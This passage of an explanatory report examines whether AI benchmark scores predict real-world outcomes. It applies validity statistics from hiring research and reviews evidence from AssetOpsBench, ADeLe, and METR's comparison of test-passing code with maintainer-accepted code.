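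Before collecting outcomes, the office freezes the scores. Zhu saved a copy of the leaderboard and recorded a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single figure. The office should also record each system's model version, reasoning setting, instructions and tools. Otherwise, if a provider updates a system, the office could match an old score to what is effectively a new one.

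The staff who judge the replies should not know the scores or choose which system answers which letter. Suppose they would accept 90% of system X's replies to easy letters and 60% of its replies to hard ones, compared with 80% and 50% for system Y. If the office sends X the hard letters because of its higher score, and Y the easy ones, staff will accept 60% of X's replies and 80% of Y's. Assigning letters at random avoids this problem. Giving every system the same letters is better still, as when Siddiqui and Perera had every model forecast the same changes.

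### Predictive and concurrent designs

In hiring, a predictive study tests applicants and measures their work later, while a concurrent study tests current employees, whose work the employer can already rate. Concurrent studies are faster, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that they supply about 80% of the evidence in reviews of hiring tests.

Predictive and concurrent designs tend to give similar coefficients. Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984), in *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982*, found that the coefficients were roughly equal, except that they were lower when employers had also used the test to decide whom to hire. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compared incumbents with applicants at two large financial institutions, using the same test and criterion, and found no significant difference.

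These results are only partly reassuring for AI. A few months' delay should matter even less for a frozen model than for a person, because the model does not gain experience or lose motivation. But developers can train their next models to do well on a benchmark, and the relation between scores and outcomes among today's systems may then fail to hold for next year's. Researchers can test for this by estimating the relation from systems released before a certain date and using it to predict the outcomes of later systems.

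Siddiqui and Perera used a third design, which compares new forecasts with outcomes that are already known. It gives quick results, but a model's training data may include the outcome. They therefore disguised the 33 cases, used only information from before each change and checked whether the models recognised the cases. Disguise alone may not be enough. In research they cite, GPT-4o identified the company, quarter and year of an anonymised earnings call from very little context.

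### Ranking, level and added value

A validity coefficient mainly measures how well scores rank systems. If scores and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, a coefficient of 0.50 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems will also have the better outcome about 67% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.80, this happens about 80% of the time.

As with strict and lenient raters, a perfect correlation can hide a constant error, such as predicted acceptance rates that are all 30 points too high. An expectancy table presents levels directly, by listing how often systems or people with a given score reach a given standard. The National Research Council illustrates this with an invented group of 400 people:

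| Job performance | Low test score | Middle test score | High test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate or better | 53% | 92% | 98% |
| Above average or better | 13% | 20% | 45% |
| Superior | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The correlation behind this table is only 0.40. An employer who needs adequate workers would still learn a lot from the test, because nearly half of the low scorers turn out to be inadequate and hardly any of the others do.

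Twelve systems are too few for such a table, so the office would have to fit a line and report its typical error. If acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting the average for every system gives a typical error of 10 points. A score with a validity coefficient of 0.50 reduces this to 8.7 points, and a coefficient of 0.80 reduces it to 6.0. These figures are slightly too low because they ignore error in the fitted line.

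A score has incremental validity if it improves on predictions made from simpler information, such as a model's size, price or release date, or an existing index. A weak baseline can exaggerate this improvement. Gevers and Daelemans used size and three benchmarks unrelated to common sense as their baseline. On a task about characters' false beliefs, adding commonsense scores raised R², the share of variance explained, by 0.77 for models from families not used to fit the predictions. But the final R² was 0.48, so the baseline alone had an R² of about −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Studies should therefore use the plain average as a baseline too.

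### What twelve systems can show

Suppose the office finds a validity coefficient of 0.50. To calculate a confidence interval, statisticians first convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with standard error 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

A correlation of 0.50 has a Fisher z of 0.549. With twelve systems, the standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(12 − 3), or 0.333, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.104 to 1.203. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.83, so the scores may be useless or excellent predictors.

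| Systems | 95% interval around 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

With twelve systems, a coefficient has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. If researchers publish only significant results, the published coefficients from studies of this size will all be at least that high, even if the true value is 0.30.

### Models from one family

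These intervals assume that the systems are independent of each other, which AI models often are not. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. Developers had trained only six of them from scratch and had made each of the others by training one of those six further. If one original is good at both the office framework's tasks and real letters, its descendants probably will be too, so together they provide little more evidence than the original alone.

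The loss of information can be estimated. For a correlation, the sampling variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (models per family − 1) × similarity in scores × similarity in outcomes

where similarity is the correlation between members of the same family. Suppose the twelve office systems come from three families of four, and both similarities are 0.70. The factor is 1 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.47, so the twelve systems carry about as much information as five independent ones. The interval around 0.50 would then run from about −0.7 to 0.96. Similar losses occur when models vote. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified the same software packages, and their combined answers were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

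The bootstrap can account for this dependence by drawing whole families instead of individual systems. The office groups the systems by the base model they descend from, then draws families with replacement until it has drawn as many as the study contains. Each time it draws a family, it includes all of that family's systems.

Three families are too few for this method because they allow only ten different combinations, and one draw in nine contains the same family three times. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against relying on the bootstrap to fix a small number of groups and says that no single cut-off separates a safe number of groups from an unsafe one. With few families, the office can recalculate the coefficient leaving out one family at a time and publish all the results. Adding a system from a new family would usually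 provide more information than adding one from a family already in the study.

Gevers and Daelemans used a stricter version of leaving families out. They had 23 models from six families, and for each family they fitted the relation on the other five and predicted the models in the one left out. They treat the results as descriptive because there are only six families. The bootstrap intervals around their correlations are probably too narrow because they resampled individual models rather than families.

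Models from different developers can belong to the same family. *Independence Tests for Language Models* found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Meta's Llama 2 70B. When developers keep a model's origins secret, researchers can look for clues in its answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a method for doing this called PhyloLM, which treats each prompt like a gene and the first four characters of the answer like a variant of that gene. Models that produce the same variants at similar frequencies are probably related.

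### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in either the score or the criterion weakens the correlation between them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

If the office framework has a reliability of 0.80 and the acceptance rates have a reliability of 0.60, the observed correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.50 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.72. This estimates the correlation between the two measures' true scores.

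A buyer cannot use true scores, though. The National Research Council notes that people make decisions with the actual, imperfect test score but want to predict performance in general. They therefore need to correct only for the criterion's unreliability, which gives 0.50 ÷ √0.60, or about 0.65. The higher figure applies to the theoretical question of how closely the ability and the outcome are related. Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction does not improve a test's predictive power.

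The correction also magnifies the uncertainty from a small sample. Dividing both ends of the interval for twelve systems by √0.48 gives −0.15 to 1.20, although no correlation can be above 1. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the two reliabilities. Choosing the lower of two reliability estimates raises the corrected correlation, so it is the less cautious choice. If the criterion's reliability were 0.40 instead of 0.60, the corrected value would rise from 0.72 to 0.88.

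Spearman's formula assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the criterion. Suppose one model judge grades both the test and the real letters, and gives higher scores to long replies. This bias could produce an observed correlation of 0.30 even if the framework had no other connection with good letters, and the correction would raise it to 0.43. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh object in principle to reading the corrected figure as a correlation between two constructs, because doing so assumes that the test measures its construct, which the study was supposed to establish.

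If staff judgements are the criterion, Sackett and colleagues recommend measuring reliability by agreement between raters rather than by consistency among one rater's answers to different questions. One employee's grades for tone, accuracy and clarity may agree closely only because that employee liked or disliked the whole reply.

### Correcting for a restricted range

Correlations are lower among systems that are nearly equal. Suppose the office studies only leading systems and finds a coefficient of 0.30, while the scores of all the systems it might consider have twice the standard deviation. The standard correction is

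corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where U is the standard deviation in the full range divided by that in the study. With U = 2, this is 0.60 ÷ √1.27, or about 0.53. The result depends heavily on U. It would be 0.43 if U were 1.5 and 0.69 if U were 3.

The corrected figure applies only to someone choosing from the full range. A buyer considering only leading systems should use 0.30. AI researchers can easily make the opposite mistake and overstate validity, because small, old models are easy to include and widen the range. If a study finds a correlation of 0.80 across a range twice as wide as the buyer's, the same formula with U = 0.5 gives about 0.55 for the buyer.

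The formula assumes that the relation between score and criterion is linear, with equal scatter at every score. Benchmark scores often violate these assumptions near the top of the scale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, each benchmark analysed was least informative about the strongest models in its range. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a benchmark yields almost no information about a system that can solve nearly all of its tasks. When the assumptions fail, the correction may be too large or too small, depending on how the relation curves.

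The formula also assumes that the score determined which systems entered the study. Employers usually hire on other grounds, and Sackett and colleagues show that this barely affects a test's validity coefficient unless those grounds correlate with the test at about 0.70 or more. Different types of hiring test nearly always correlate below 0.50, so the effect is usually small in hiring. But AI benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.79 on average in Zhu's leaderboard data, so a study of the "top ten" on one benchmark will narrow the range of scores on most others. Other formulas correct for this indirect selection, but they require more information about how the systems were chosen.

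Corrections of this kind misled hiring researchers for decades. Analysts took values of U from predictive studies, where employers had selected on the test, and applied them to concurrent studies, where the range was hardly restricted. After removing such corrections, Sackett and colleagues estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.31 rather than 0.51. They advise against correcting without trustworthy standard deviations for both groups, and suggest saying instead that the observed coefficient is probably too low.

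Even a justified correction can more than double a correlation. In the military project, the median correlation between a general aptitude test and hands-on performance across 23 occupations was 0.26 before the range correction and 0.38 after it. For specialists in precision measuring equipment, it rose from 0.28 to 0.66. The National Research Council recommends publishing both the uncorrected and corrected figures. If a study needs to correct for both range restriction and unreliability, and it estimated the criterion's reliability from the same narrow group, it should correct for unreliability first.

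### Removing the release-date trend

To allow for the progress over time that raises both scores and outcomes, researchers can use a partial correlation. It estimates what remains of the validity coefficient after removing the part of each measure that a straight line through release dates can predict. If the score and the criterion correlate 0.80 with each other and 0.85 each with release date, it is

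(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 ÷ 0.2775, or about 0.28

In this example, date alone explains 72% of the variance in outcomes, and the benchmark score alone explains 64%. Together they explain 74%, so the score adds only about 2 percentage points beyond date alone.

The 0.80 is relevant to an office deciding whether to replace a two-year-old system, although the office could also base that decision on release dates. The 0.28 is closer to what an office needs when choosing between systems released in the same month.

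Small changes in the inputs can change the partial correlation a lot. It would be 0.44 if the two correlations with date were 0.80 instead of 0.85, and 0.04 if they were 0.89. With twelve independent systems, the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.28 runs from about −0.39 to 0.75.

Removing the trend also makes the remaining scores less reliable, because it removes real differences and leaves the random error. If the score has a reliability of 0.90, error is 10% of its variance before the adjustment and 36% afterwards. If the same is true of the criterion, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation from 0.28 to about 0.44.

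The adjustment assumes a steady trend, but progress may come in jumps. It can also remove real gains in ability along with the trend, as adjusting for a general factor can. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains why the correlations cannot show whether this has happened. Both the correlations and the statistical test would be the same whether the third variable produces a misleading association or is a step in a real causal chain. Studying only systems released around the same time avoids the adjustment, but it leaves fewer systems and a narrower range.

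### Added value when the existing score is noisy

Researchers often use the same partial correlation to claim that a new benchmark measures something an existing one misses. The result can be misleading if the existing score contains random error. Suppose the new and existing office scores measure the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.80, and that ability correlates 0.80 with acceptance rates. Each score then correlates about 0.72 with acceptance rates, and the two correlate 0.80 with each other. After controlling for the existing score, the new one still has a partial correlation of 0.34 with acceptance rates, although it measures nothing new.

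*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. The analysis with heat ratings found a false link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

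More data makes this error more likely, because the small false effect caused by the noise is easier to detect in a large sample. In one of their scenarios, with 30,000 observations and a reliability of 0.80, researchers would wrongly claim added value 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Few studies of AI have that many models, but leaderboard samples can run into the thousands, as in Kearns's analysis of 4,395.

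Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for the reliability of each measure. These models need larger samples than ordinary regression, and twelve systems would be far too few. The office can still make the more modest claim that using both scores improves prediction. In the example, it raises the explained variance in acceptance rates from 51% to 57%, because two noisy measurements of one ability are better than one. That gain may be worth paying for, but the office could get a similar one by running more tasks from the existing test.

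## Do scores predict performance on unseen tasks?

Predictive validity is easiest to study when the criterion is another test. The invented office could give its twelve systems a second set of letters tomorrow instead of waiting months for staff to use the systems. Adding more systems would cost only the price of running them. Zhu's analysis of economic benchmarks took this approach, predicting one column of a leaderboard from the others.

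If scores on one test predict scores on a second, that is weaker evidence that they predict performance at real work than that they predict scores on further tests, because tests often share a format or a grader. A failure to predict scores on the second test is more informative, because scores that do not carry over to similar tasks are unlikely to carry over to a workplace. But this holds only if both tests are long enough to give reliable scores.

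### A competition with hidden tasks

AssetOpsBench tests AI agents on industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing a fault in a chiller or writing a work order. A competition based on it registered 149 teams in autumn 2025, but only about two dozen ever scored above zero. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) compared the teams' scores on 11 public tasks with their scores on 11 hidden tasks, which involved types of equipment absent from the public set.

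Teams in the planning track changed the instructions that turn a request into a plan, while teams in the execution track changed how the agent carries out a given plan. Every team had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B. The organisers ran each team's best public entry on the hidden tasks.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
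| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

In planning, the teams ranked in a fairly similar order on the hidden tasks, but the average score fell by 11 points. Some of that drop was to be expected, because the best of several attempts is usually partly due to luck. The new equipment may also have made the hidden tasks harder, and the competition data are not enough to separate the two causes.

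For execution, Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". Thirteen teams are too few to support that, since the interval for the correlation includes moderate positive values. The changes in rank also came from a few tasks. The public leader solved 8 public tasks and 5 hidden ones, and two other teams went from 5 to 7. If an agent would solve 55% of all such tasks, its score on a set of 11 has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

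The execution teams also shared a model and a plan, so the real differences between them were probably small, which lowers reliability further. If the scores on each set of tasks had a reliability of 0.40, two tests of the same skill would correlate at only about 0.40, which is inside the interval. The result could mean that execution skill does not transfer to new equipment, or that 11 tasks are too few to measure it.

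The data suggest that planning scores transferred better than execution scores. A difference this large between the two correlations would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the two groups of teams were independent, but 11 teams were in both.

The official ranking, which combined both tracks, was also sensitive to the scoring formula. The winner led by 0.23 points on a scale of 0 to 100 and would have come second if the tracks had counted equally. Patel and colleagues tried 80 versions of the scoring formula, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

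### Three tests of transfer

An overlapping team of authors uses the competition as evidence in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper that contains no new experiment. There Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards should rank agents by how well their standing holds up on other tasks, rather than by their average score. They propose three tests, each harder than the last:

- **Held-out tasks.** Split a benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of tasks in both parts, and compare the rankings.
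- **New task groups.** Rank the agents on all but one group of tasks, such as those about chillers and compressors, and see whether the ranking holds for the remaining group, such as hydraulic pumps. Repeat for every group.
- **Reworded tasks.** Paraphrase the request, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details. An agent that can really do the task should do equally well on both versions.

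They also state what would have to be true for their position to stand, and promise to publish it as refuted if a controlled experiment shows otherwise:

1. The rank correlation between original and new tasks is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.
2. In at least 10% of random splits, agents from the top three drop out of the top five.
3. Agents with higher averages tend to have less stable ranks on new tasks, with a correlation above 0.2.
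4. The top ten under the proposed ranking overlaps with the ordinary top ten by less than 0.85, where overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.

Few evaluation papers contain commitments like this, but two of the thresholds are easy to meet. If the two top-ten lists share nine agents, their overlap is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, so replacing a single agent satisfies the fourth condition.

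Noise alone can lower the correlation between agents' scores on two sets of tasks. If each part of a split benchmark gives scores with a reliability of 0.80, the expected correlation between them is 0.80, even if the agents' true order is identical in both. A short, noisy benchmark would therefore make skill appear not to transfer, even if it does. A held-out test on a random split shows how much noise disturbs the ranking when the kind of task stays the same. Only a further drop in correlation on new task groups would be evidence that skill fails to transfer. For this comparison, the two sets of tasks need to be similar in length, because shorter sets are noisier.

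The competition results are consistent with the position but do not establish it. The planning interval extends to 0.87, so it does not exclude 0.85. The execution interval does exclude 0.85, but unreliable scores could explain that. Patel and colleagues call the execution result only suggestive and say the evidence overall is too limited to confirm their view. They also cite a study of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

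Another example concerns the level of performance rather than the ranking. On PHMForge, an industrial maintenance benchmark, the pass rate was 84.1% for tasks about bearings and 42.7% for tasks about motors. Anyone who took the bearing score as a measure of how well the agent diagnoses machines in general would have greatly overestimated its performance on motors. But if every agent's score were lower on motors by the same amount, the bearing scores would still rank the agents correctly.

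### Rating what each question demands

A score on one set of tasks doesn't show how the next set differs. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is meant to supply that information by rating the questions themselves (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, *Nature*). It is one of the few frameworks whose developers tested both agreement between raters and prediction on unseen tasks.

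ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten could answer a level-2 question and one in 100 a level-3 question, though Zhou and colleagues leave checking these proportions against people's answers to later work. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. ADeLe also gives each question a nineteenth number for how hard its answer is to guess.

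GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each of the 18 scales:

1. Take one scale, such as knowledge of natural sciences, and keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher.
2. Plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve.
3. Read off the level at which the model would succeed half of the time.

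Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on the natural science scale, and it correctly answered 62% of the questions used to estimate it. Adding many more level-5 questions would lower the percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same. Like that percentage, an ordinary benchmark average depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

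Comparing a model's abilities with the demands of the questions can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning is 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands level 2, while typical questions in the hard part of OlymMATH reach 4 or 5 on some scales.

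The ratings also show what a benchmark demands besides the ability in its name. Zhou and colleagues set two standards. First, the demands a benchmark is meant to test should average at least 2 and vary enough to separate weak from strong models. Second, all other demands should average below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. For example, one set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but the demands that met the first standard were for knowledge of applied and social sciences. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, and a few benchmarks might do well on both standards under looser ones.

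### Did people agree with the ratings?

Five people, all authors of the paper, checked the rubrics on 900 questions, 50 for each rubric. Three of them rated each question independently. They then discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − variance of the ratings ÷ variance if raters used every level equally often

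If raters chose whole-number scores from 0 to 5 uniformly at random, the variance would be 35 ÷ 12, or about 2.92. If three raters give a question a 2, a 3 and a 3, the variance of their ratings is 0.33 and r_WG is 1 − 0.33 ÷ 2.92, or 0.89.

| Comparison | Average r_WG | Range over the 18 rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, before discussion | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| GPT-4o with the people's agreed ratings | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.94 |

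Zhou and colleagues treat values above 0.7 as good, but the index is lenient. The formula defines chance agreement as ratings spread over all six levels. If raters picked at random between two neighbouring levels, r_WG would average about 0.91, higher than the real raters achieved. With three neighbouring levels it would average about 0.77, which still counts as good. The index measures how close the ratings of one question are, but does not measure whether raters can tell one question from another.

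The sample included at least three questions from every level, so the raters probably had to tell the levels apart. An intraclass correlation or Krippendorff's alpha would show how well they did this, and a rank correlation would also help. The preprint, under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), describes the GPT-4o figures as rank correlations in one place, but its table and the *Nature* paper identify them as r_WG.

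The difference between 0.86 and 0.83 also doesn't show that GPT-4o rates better than a person, because agreeing on ratings had already removed some individual errors, as a majority vote would. The raters had also helped to develop ADeLe, so outside raters who had only the rubrics might agree less. Agreement was lowest for knowledge of social sciences (0.70) and applied sciences (0.73), which the raters blamed on unfamiliar subjects, cultural differences and fatigue, among other things.

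Predicting performance is a separate check on the ratings, since random ratings would not predict it. When DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the rater, r_WG with the agreed ratings was 0.83 and the predictions were about as good. With a much smaller Llama model, r_WG was 0.74 and the predictions were moderately worse.

### Predicting single answers

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of the 15 models to predict from a question's 19 numbers whether that model would answer correctly. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. They compared these forests with two predictors that used the question's wording instead. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task, and the other was a random forest that used an average of numerical codes for the words.

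They tested all three predictors on questions from familiar tasks, from tasks left out of the training data, and from whole benchmarks left out of it. The table gives the AUC, which Desai and colleagues also used. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

| Questions from | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
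| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The small fall on new tasks is less impressive because many of those tasks closely resembled tasks in the training data. Each subject in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, counts as a separate task, so a predictor tested on its law questions could have learned from history and philosophy questions in the same format. On new benchmarks, which are a harder test, predictions based on demand levels lost more than a quarter of their advantage over guessing.

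Zhou and colleagues also mention the usual practice of quoting a model's overall average, which has an AUC of 0.50 because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly. For familiar tasks, the model's average on each benchmark is a fairer baseline. GPT-4o got 98.9% of date arithmetic questions right but only 27.2% of the chemistry questions. The published averages and question counts imply an AUC of about 0.81 for a GPT-4o predictor that uses only a question's source. Predictions from the demand levels have an AUC of 0.88, so most of their success on familiar tasks could come from distinguishing between benchmarks.

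No such average exists for a benchmark that the model has never taken. The demand levels still reach 0.83 for GPT-4o in that case, which is the best evidence for the framework. But the preprint's results for individual models show that this success is uneven:

| Model | Demand levels, familiar tasks | Demand levels, new benchmarks | Fine-tuned Llama, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
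| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last two models reason at length before answering, as today's leading models do. For the six such models in the study, the demand levels gave an AUC of 0.68 to 0.73 on new benchmarks, only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the fine-tuned Llama. The average of 0.75 is therefore probably too optimistic for current systems.

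The demand levels have a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how closely predicted chances match actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the average gap for o1 was 1.5 percentage points with the demand levels and 9.5 with the fine-tuned Llama. Over all 15 models, the gaps were about 4 and 12 points. When the gap is small, evaluators can estimate how many questions a model will get right, even if they can't tell which ones. But a small gap can hide larger errors on individual benchmarks, because an overestimate on one may cancel out an underestimate on another.

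Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall on new benchmarks to gaps in the 20 benchmarks, which cover only some combinations of demands and contain few questions too hard for the best models. More varied questions might improve the predictions, but nobody has shown this yet. The shortage of hard questions matters more now than when they ran the study, because all 15 models date from early 2025 or before. Some of the best models' abilities were already above 5, where the estimates extrapolate the curve beyond the rated levels.

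Every question also has a checkable answer. Zhou and colleagues removed about 12% of the questions because two model judges did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly, and had already dropped others that seemed subjective or ambiguous. This makes the data cleaner, but the study does not show how well demand levels would predict success on ambiguous tasks, such as the unclear letters that offices often receive.

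### Ranking systems and predicting answers are different problems

The competition correlations and the AUC figures measure different things, so 0.69 and 0.75 are not comparable. The correlations show how well public scores predict the order of teams, while the AUC figures show how well demand levels separate the questions a single model gets right from those it gets wrong.

We can sometimes predict which letters a system will handle correctly but not which system will do better, or the reverse. Suppose the office has 60 easy letters and 40 hard ones, and systems X and Y each handle 57 of the easy letters and 8 of the hard ones correctly. Knowing which letters are hard predicts success with an AUC of 0.90 for both systems, but it gives no reason to prefer either one. Now suppose X handles 80% of letters correctly and Y 60%, whatever the difficulty. A test of 100 letters will almost always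 rank X first, but knowing their difficulty won't help predict which ones X will get wrong.

An office choosing a supplier needs the ranking, but one that already has a system and wants to pass risky letters to staff needs a prediction for each letter. An AUC of 0.71, the figure for o1 on new benchmarks, is modest for that purpose. Given one letter the system would handle well and one it would get wrong, the predictor would rate the second as safer 29% of the time.

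ADeLe's 16,108 questions allow precise statements about one model's answers, but they come from only 20 benchmarks, so they provide far fewer independent tests of whether predictions carry over to a new benchmark. ADeLe compares 15 models from three developers, and some of the models are closely related.

Researchers could also use the ADeLe data to study rankings. They could add up each model's predicted chances of answering each question correctly on a benchmark left out of training, then compare the resulting order with the real one. Ranking all 15 models would be too easy, because their overall accuracy ranges from 10% to 84% and almost any test would put the weakest last. Ranking only the five or six strongest would be a better test and closer to the choice buyers face.

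## Do scores predict results in real work?

The AssetOpsBench competition and ADeLe used further tests as the criterion. At work, other conditions change along with the tasks. Someone other than the benchmark's grader decides whether a result is good enough, requests leave out details, and a person often has to ask the model for help and then act on its answer. A high-scoring model can disappoint for any of these reasons. Some recent studies changed only one of these conditions, which helps to separate the causes.

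### Maintainers instead of automatic tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a software fix as a success if it passes automatic tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), the evaluation organisation METR checked whether the software's maintainers would accept the same fixes. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging adds it to the project.

METR recruited four active maintainers of open-source projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 code changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. All but 31 had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

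The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these changes as about 90% ready to merge, so minor issues probably caused many of the rejections. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34%, for instance, would become 50%.

| Average over five models | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
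|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass the tests | about 58% | about 58% |
| Changes that maintainers would merge | about 23% | about 34% |
| Published gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |

The percentages in the first two rows follow from the two published gaps. The models, issues and code stayed the same, so the gap comes from the change of grader.

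The adjustment is the correction for a judge's known errors with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, so it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one in ten of the bad changes that had passed the tests, the adjusted gap would be about 28 points. The 68% comes from 47 changes, and its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would give gaps of about 15 and 29 points. METR's standard errors leave out this uncertainty, but the gap is clear at both ends of the interval.

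The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so pytest's large gap could reflect that person's standards rather than the project's.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work. The models had one attempt at each issue, whereas human contributors normally revise their changes after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about code quality. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they usually rely on. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

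### What five models can show

METR also converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, measured by how long a person would need.

| Model | Issues on which it passed the tests, of 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
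| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The rank correlation between the two sets of time horizons is 0.46, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to 0.96. The tests could therefore rank models almost perfectly or largely in reverse. METR had hundreds of code changes, enough to estimate the average gap precisely, but the precision of a validity coefficient depends on the number of models. There were only five, and four came from one company. The design also builds in some correlation, because METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject.

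The average gap also doesn't help much in choosing a model if the gap varies between models. GPT-5 had the second-best test results, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, so subtracting the average 24 points from every score could rank GPT-5 too high.

With so few models, the evidence on trends is weak too. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the direction reversed. With 95 issues, each model's adjusted rate has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so a real improvement of 10 points from one model to the next could easily go undetected. The blog Entropic Thoughts nevertheless concluded that language models had not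 improved at programming for over a year, after fitting several curves to METR's merge rates and finding that a constant predicted them better than a rising line.

### Vaguer requests

*RealSWE* (2026) replaces the original problem statements with sparser ones, closer to what users actually write. All seven models tested solved fewer tasks, losing between 10.3% and 16.2% of their original scores. At the average loss of 13.6%, a score of 60% becomes about 52%. Success rates fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes but only 3.7 on requests for new features.

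The agents took slightly more steps on the sparse requests, apparently looking for the missing information, but this did not make up for the loss. If sparse requests and strict maintainers each reduced success independently, a model with a benchmark score of 60% would produce a mergeable change for about 30% of realistic requests.

### Medical advice with a person in between

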